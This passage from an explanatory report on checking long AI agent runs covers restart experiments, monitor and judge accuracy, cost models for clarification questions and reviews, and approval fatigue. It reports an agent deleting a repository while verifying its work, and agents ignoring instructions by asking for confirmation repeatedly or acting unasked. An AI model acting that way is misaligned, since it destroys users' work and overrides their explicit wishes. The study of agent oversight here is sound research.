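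The decisive step is also hard to locate exactly. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the same step again only 28% of the time. In four of the 47 runs, the reported decisive step comes after the reported point of no return. When an erosion failure has several small drops of nearly the same size, the timing of the largest one means little.

#### How well hindsight does

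The restarts also test the labels. The four judging models, which included GPT-6 Astra, marked 162 first mistakes using the instructions that Rahman and colleagues wrote. Only seven were at the step where the run's chance of success dropped most. The chance of success did not drop in about two thirds of the cases where the researchers measured it just before and just after a marked step. The two GPT-6 judges also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded.

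A human annotator who didn't know the outcomes did better on successful runs, marking a mistake in only one of ten. But in the failed runs, 18 of the 23 steps this person marked came after the largest drop in the chance of success, and at five of the ten steps the researchers tested, that chance had not fallen. If people in general notice an error only once its consequences appear, studies based on human labels could place the turning point too late, and failures might begin even earlier than Zhao and colleagues report.

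That inference needs caution because it rests on one annotator, who was looking for the earliest mistake, while Zhao and colleagues asked their annotators for the error that determined the outcome. The annotators in *Failure as a Process* also knew that the runs had failed, which could bias their labels the other way, towards a small early mistake that did no harm.

The measured curves were useful for deciding when to restart, but the judges' labels were not. The researchers calculated that restarting each failed run at the best measured point would raise expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting wherever a judge saw a mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 points, partly because the judges would also have stopped good runs. In a check with 240 real restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. But a live monitor couldn't use the curves directly,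 because each one takes hundreds of extra runs to produce.

### Why the revenue run falls outside these studies

Shen and colleagues could measure only tasks that the agent sometimes solved. Of the 150 tasks, the agent solved 77 in all eight attempts and 28 in none, and they took their failed runs from the 21 tasks with two to six successes. If every attempt at the revenue task uses January to March, V is zero at the start and cannot fall at step 3. Their method would class the task as doomed and leave it out.

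That may be the usual case for a misreading. In Turing's terminal tasks, more than four in five attempts at some tasks failed by computing the right thing over the wrong set. The user's wording and the model's default interpretation together decide such a run before its first step. The run has no later turning point, and restarting it or rolling it back would help only if that brought new information.

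The age of the models matters too. Zhao and colleagues collected runs from May 2025 onward, and their best combination passed 45% of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has since solved 81.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one attempt, according to Rahman and colleagues. The two sets of tasks differ, so the figures are only a rough guide to progress, but newer agents probably make fewer slips like the one with the silent command. Their remaining failures may come later in the run, as the SWE-bench results of Kim and colleagues suggest for stronger models. Or a growing share of them may be misreadings, since an agent can get better at using a terminal and still not know which quarter the employee meant. These studies don't show which is happening.

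### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Restarting runs could settle much of this if the experiment varied what the agent learns at each restart. Researchers would need long tasks with requests that have two plausible readings, a grader that knows the right one, and some tasks where the agent's default reading is correct. They would run current agents, take the runs that followed the wrong reading, and restart copies from several points in each. Every copy would continue under one of five conditions:

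- The agent receives no help.
- The user tells the agent which reading is right.
- The agent sees the user's original words again, with its own notes removed.
- A checker that has read the request and can open the same files, but has not seen the agent's work, sends the agent its own reading.
- The user gives the right reading, and the system also returns the files to their state before the misreading.

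If the user's answer helped much more at step 5 than at step 25, that would be a strong reason to ask first. If it helped almost as much late in the run, once the system had restored the files, asking early would matter less and rollback would be a reasonable substitute. If the original words alone led agents to the right reading, re-grounding would be enough. If the checker's reading helped but the original words did not, that would support using an independent view. Gulati and colleagues tested the user's answer at five points, but their clearest results came from runs of 6 to 20 actions, and they did not test the other remedies.

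A separate part of the experiment would test who can tell that a run is going wrong. Monitors would read unfinished runs without knowing the outcome. Some would also see the request, and others would have both the request and access to the files. Each run with the wrong reading would be paired with a run on the same task with the right reading, so that a monitor couldn't score well by recognising hard tasks.

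With six restart points, five conditions and 16 attempts at each, the experiment would take 480 continuations per failed run, somewhat more than Shen and colleagues used. It would also share their replay problem, since only 74% of their recorded runs could be replayed exactly. But it would cover the tasks they had to leave out. An agent that misreads a request every time has no chance of success to lose when it continues without help, but telling it what the user meant could still raise that chance.

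## The dispute over what a check costs and where to place it

Researchers who agreed on when runs go wrong could still disagree about when to check them, because each remedy uses a different resource. Asking the user a question takes their attention, and the run may wait hours for an answer. Rollback discards work that took computation to produce. Re-grounding takes few resources, but an agent that drops its old output also loses useful findings. An independent check either takes computation and delays the result or takes a second person's time. Someone who thinks attention is the scarce resource will want the agent to go ahead, while someone who expects a wrong result to do serious damage will want more checks.

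### The cost of one check

A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. It is a constructed example, not a published result, and it measures every cost in steps of agent work. Suppose the agent may have misread the request at the start and one check takes place during the run:

expected cost = c + q × [d × s + (1 − d) × (N + L)]

- c is the cost of the check.
- q is the chance that the agent has misread the request.
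- s is the step at which the check takes place.
- d is the chance that the check catches a misreading.
- N is the length of the run.
- L is the damage that a wrong result does after delivery.

If the check catches the misreading, the agent discards s steps and redoes them. If the check misses it, the whole run is wasted and the damage occurs. The formula counts only the excess over a clean run. The table uses q = 0.3, N = L = 100 and c = 2.

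| Check | Step | Chance of catching the misreading | Expected cost in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 60 |
| Early check | 10 | 0.8 | 16.4 |
| Later, better check | 50 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Early self-check | 10 | 0.1 | 56.3 |

All of these inputs are invented, so only the comparisons between rows mean anything. Subtracting the cost with a check from the cost without one shows what drives them:

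saving = q × d × (N + L − s) − c

The early check is worthwhile as long as it uses fewer than 45.6 steps, so it hardly matters whether c is 2 or 5. The self-check is worthwhile only below 5.7 steps. Moving the early check from step 10 to step 3 saves only 1.7 steps, while raising its detection rate from 0.8 to 0.9 saves 5.7.

The later check is better once L exceeds 270 steps, because catching more misreadings then matters more than discarding less work. With L at 1,000, the total loss is 48.5 steps with the check at step 50 and 70.4 with the check at step 10. Perhaps unexpectedly, the case for checking early is therefore strongest when mistakes are fairly harmless.

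The four views concern different parts of the formula. Asking first brings s close to zero. Rollback justifies the assumption that a caught misreading wastes only s steps, because without it someone has to find the work that depended on the misreading. Re-grounding is meant to raise d with little increase in c, while an independent check raises both.

The detection rates in the table are probably too high. The monitor in *Failure as a Process* caught 32% of false premises when it had the requirements. At that rate (d = 0.32), the cost of the check at step 10 rises from 16.4 to 43.8, which is still better than no check, but by much less.

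The formula also leaves out false alarms. Rahman and colleagues found a 55% false-alarm rate for GPT-5.5 on software runs. At that rate, if the agent restarted after every false alarm, it would lose about 20 steps with the check at step 10 and about 41 with the check at step 50. A checker that raises false alarms therefore does less harm early, when there is little work to throw away.

A second check helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If the checks at steps 10 and 50 miss misreadings independently, the run loses 10.3 steps with both in place. If both miss the same misreadings, the second catches nothing new and the run loses 18.4 steps, more than with the early check alone.

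### How often to check

The model above has one possible error, at the start. An agent can also make new errors later, such as a false belief about a file it has just opened. Suppose errors arise at a constant rate of λ per step and a check every k steps always finds them. The checks cost c/k per step. If the agent redoes only the work that came after an error, it loses about half an interval each time, or λk/2 per step:

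cost per step = c/k + λk/2, which is lowest at k = √(2c/λ)

With c = 2 and λ = 0.01, the best interval is 20 steps. Checking every 10 or 40 steps raises this overhead from 0.20 to 0.25 per step, so a rough interval is good enough.

Young derived the rule in 1974, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, for programs that save their progress in case the machine fails. For an IBM computer with 14.72 hours between failures and 15 seconds per save, the formula gave 21 minutes between saves. Practitioners have used it for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

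Young assumed that someone notices a failure at about the moment it happens, but an agent's error can stay hidden until the next check. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived the rule for that case. Their agent returns to the last accepted checkpoint and redoes the whole interval, and this continues until the interval passes. If ε is the chance of an error at each step, an interval of k steps is clean with probability (1 − ε)^k, so a run of n steps costs

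(n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^−k

If the checker can't tell where the error began, the agent has to redo the whole interval, and the best interval is about √(c/ε) instead of √(2c/ε). For c = 2 and an error rate of 1%, the exact formula gives about 13 steps, compared with 20 if the agent can keep the sound part of the interval. The difference is small, since checking every 20 steps when 13 is best raises the total work by only about 2%.

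A more important condition is that a check takes the same amount of work however many steps it covers. Zhao, Guo and colleagues show that if the work grows in proportion to the number of steps examined, it is best to check after every step. A model that reads the full record comes close to this case. Answering a question such as "Do you mean February to April?" takes the user the same effort at step 3 as at step 30, so asking it less often saves nothing.

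They tested the rule on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic operations, each depending on the one before. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong, and a check counted as 0.874 of a model call. The rule, fixed beforehand, chose a check every 4 steps. On 100 new chains, that policy failed once and used 25.2 calls, as forecast, the fewest of any policy that met the target of at most 10% failures. However, an ordinary program checked each interval and was never wrong. The arithmetic also left nothing to misread, so the test supports the spacing of checks but not their ability to catch misreadings.

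#### When errors cluster early

Errors probably don't arrive at a constant rate. GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply between points in a chain, and Young noted that machine failures cluster because "you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't". Evidence suggests that many of the decisive errors in long agent runs come early.

The interval rule can use a different error rate λ for each part of a run. Suppose a 100-step run still averages one error, but the rate is 0.055 per step for the first 10 steps and 0.005 afterwards. The best interval is then about 9 steps at the start and 28 later, so the four checks fall near steps 9, 37, 65 and 93 instead of 20, 40, 60 and 80.

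A misreading is the extreme case, because the agent usually commits to it at one point. Once the employee has confirmed the months in the revenue run, asking again at steps 20 and 40 takes more of their time and adds no information. Later checks are for catching errors the agent makes after that.

### What checks cost in published tests

The measured cost of a check varies widely. *Sherlock* (2025), a study of workflows made of several model calls, found that a single verifier can multiply the delay by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2. It concludes that checking only the last stage misses the chance to correct errors early, while checking every stage compounds the cost.

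*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower costs for whole agent runs. It compares 17 designs across seven coding models on subsets of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified. Some designs told the agent to check its own work, while others added a critic, a separate model that started with a fresh context and could run its own tests but not change the files.

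| Design | Gain on terminal tasks, in points | Gain on software tasks, in points | Cost compared with no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| Reminders during the run | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.75 to 0.93 times (output tokens only) |
| Rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 times |
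| Review by a critic before acceptance | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

Much of the gap with *Sherlock* probably comes from the baseline each study divides by. The same verifier adds a large percentage to the cost of one short model call but a small percentage to the cost of a run with many steps. The critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, was also a different model from the ones that did the coding, and the harness priced the critic and the coding models separately. *Sherlock* reports maximum values, whereas these are averages.

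Rejecting the agent's attempt to finish was more costly than using the critic and usually gained less. The agent got more time but kept its own view of the task, so this fits the earlier evidence that self-checks are weak. Agents rarely checked their work without prompting. Only 6.2% to 13.6% of their file-editing turns were followed by a recognised checking command before the next edit or the end of the run.

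Checks can also cause failures. One agent, told to verify its work, deleted a repository to prepare for another test, which removed a component that the deployment needed. The agent tried to rebuild the repository but failed the task, which the same model had passed without being told to verify.

The spacing of the scores suggests that each benchmark subset had fewer than 30 tasks, each tried three times, so differences of a point or two between designs mean little. The requests were also fairly complete, so the gains show that a late review catches slips and forgotten requirements at modest cost, but not that it would catch an early misreading, such as the wrong quarter.

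### How often agents ask and users object

In practice, agents rarely ask for clarification, and users do most of the checking afterward. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is everything it does in response to one prompt. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts.

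Developers also discarded much of the agents' code, saving only 59.4% of it to the project. They drop code for many reasons, though, so the remaining roughly 40% doesn't measure misreading.

Figures from Anthropic suggest that agents ask more often than *SWE-chat* found. According to the blog of Cosmic, a software company, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that on the most complex goals, Claude Code asked a clarifying question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. The difference may come partly from the fact that these figures cover only the most complex goals. Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't explain it. The developers they studied are early adopters who work in public, so they may not be typical.

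The measured rate of user objections also depends on the definition. Tang and colleagues, whose sessions partly come from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, found only 0.05 episodes of friction per user turn in command-line tools and 0.13 in code editors. They counted a dispute over several turns as one episode and discarded nearly half of the candidate episodes for lack of evidence, whereas *SWE-chat* counts any report that something failed as pushback. Multiplying Tang and colleagues' rates by the share of episodes labelled as misread intent gives a visible misreading in roughly 1% of command-line turns and 4% of editor turns. The true rates must be higher, because developers don't notice every misreading.

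Those rates make the agents' reluctance to ask look more reasonable. Most turns are short. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that one prompt sets off around 10 actions on average, though sometimes over 100. Suppose a two-step question has a 0.8 chance of catching a misreading. Under the model above, asking it at step 1 of a 10-step turn with no later damage is worthwhile only if the chance of a misreading exceeds 28%. For the 100-step run in the table, with the check at step 10, the threshold is 1.3%. Asking rarely can therefore be right for short, supervised work but wrong for long runs, and an average over all turns mostly reflects the short ones.

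The friction study found that 91% of the resolutions visible in the logs needed explicit correction from the developer. That often-quoted figure covers only the 1,504 episodes (9.3%) in which the conversation showed how the problem ended. The agent corrected itself in 3% of these. But the study identified episodes by looking for pushback, so it would mostly miss cases where the agent fixed its mistake before anyone complained. The figure therefore shows that developers do a lot of correcting, but not that agents almost never correct themselves.

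The value of a check may be changing as models improve. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from real coding sessions with a simulated user, found that better-performing agents received fewer corrections. Tang and colleagues found that friction per turn declined between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share of episodes due to misread intent showed no significant trend within either type of tool.

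A lower chance of a misreading, q, makes each check less valuable, but longer runs and larger stakes make it more valuable. If q halves while N + L doubles, the early check is worth slightly more than before. Stakes seem higher where developers delegate more. Of the episodes that caused damage, 7.8% of those in command-line tools affected outside systems, compared with 1.6% of those in editors.

### Too many questions and unread approvals

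An agent that asks too often also causes friction. Tang and colleagues collected examples of agents breaking instructions, including cases in which developers told the agent not to ask for confirmation and it kept asking, even after repeated complaints. They don't count these cases separately, so it is unclear how common over-asking is compared with guessing. The same agents can also act too soon. When one developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, the agent changed the format instead of answering.

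A bigger objection to asking is that people stop reading what they approve. Claude Code asks permission by default before it runs commands or changes files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. It calls the result "approval fatigue". The developer Simon Willison agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real".

The 93% acceptance rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Most commands may be harmless, in which case a careful reader would approve most of them too. A better measure would be how often users approve an action they would have rejected after reading it properly. The acceptance rate does show that most prompts don't change what the agent does, which gives users a reason to stop paying attention.

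In the model, inattention lowers the detection rate d. If the employee reads only one in four of the plans she approves, d falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the expected cost of the check at step 10 rises from 16.4 steps to 50.6. Asking more questions could make this worse, since each extra prompt may make her less likely to read the next one. That is a reason to ask only about the few choices on which much later work depends.

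Permission prompts also focus the employee on whether an action is safe, rather than on whether the agent understood the task. The revenue agent might ask, "May I run this query on the orders table?" The query contains the dates, but reading a table is safe, so the employee could read the query carefully, approve it correctly and still not notice the wrong quarter.

With experience, users seem to approve fewer actions individually and watch more. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from Anthropic's study that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Cosmic reports that the share is over 40% by 750 sessions, but that these users also interrupt more often. They check when something looks wrong instead of before each action. This works only for visible errors, and only while someone is watching. In the revenue run, a person who watched the queries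 and charts go by without reading the dates would see nothing wrong.

### Checking the plan, the first artefact or the final output

What a check examines affects both how likely it is to catch a misreading and how much work has already gone into it.

| What the employee examines | Step in the revenue run | What could reveal the wrong quarter | Work to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 3 | The dates, if the plan states them | About 3 steps |
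| The first artefact | About 11 | A small table with columns for January, February and March | About 11 steps |
| The final output | 40 | The same columns, the charts and the remark about January | Up to 40 steps, plus anything that others have acted on |

A plan takes the least work to correct, and it covers decisions that people already expect to make. Anthropic found that users make about 70% of the planning decisions in a session and about 20% of the execution decisions. But a plan can repeat the user's ambiguous words, and it is easy to approve a long one without reading it. With the values from the first table, a plan check at step 3 has to catch 77% of misreadings to match an artefact check at step 10 that catches 80%. So waiting seven steps is worthwhile if a table the agent has produced makes the mistake even a little easier to see.

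The first artefact is also a good place for a check because people often discover what they want by looking at something, which may partly explain why the clients behind *SWE-Clar* kept adding requirements. An agent can also produce the first artefact early. It could calculate revenue for one region and show the employee a table with three monthly columns before removing duplicates, converting currencies and drawing charts. She would have to read only four numbers and three headings. This doesn't work for every task, because some, such as repairing a program's internal structure, produce nothing a user can judge until late.

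A check on the final output covers all the work, but it comes too late to prevent anything except later damage. In the model, a check at step 100 that catches 90% of misreadings takes 35 steps, more than twice as many as the early check. It becomes more valuable as L grows, and it also catches errors that arose after an earlier check. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested critics at this stage, and the critics' moderate overhead supports using a final review in addition to an early question.

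Results conflict on what the reviewer should see at the end. On terminal tasks, critics that read the agent's whole record gained more (8.4 and 9.5 points) than critics that saw only its changes (5.9 and 6.9). On software tasks, and on tasks with visual results such as games and data explorers, the best critic saw only the changes. People judged the visual results without knowing which design had produced them. The full record can help a critic find a slip, but in the revenue run the critic would also see the agent's reading, "January to March", dozens of times.

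None of these studies compared checks on a plan, a first artefact and a final output for requests that agents tend to misread, so the detection rates for the three are still guesses. The employee's situation does suggest a rough order. She needs a few seconds to see that April is missing from a table, and she has to see it before the summary reaches the regional managers.
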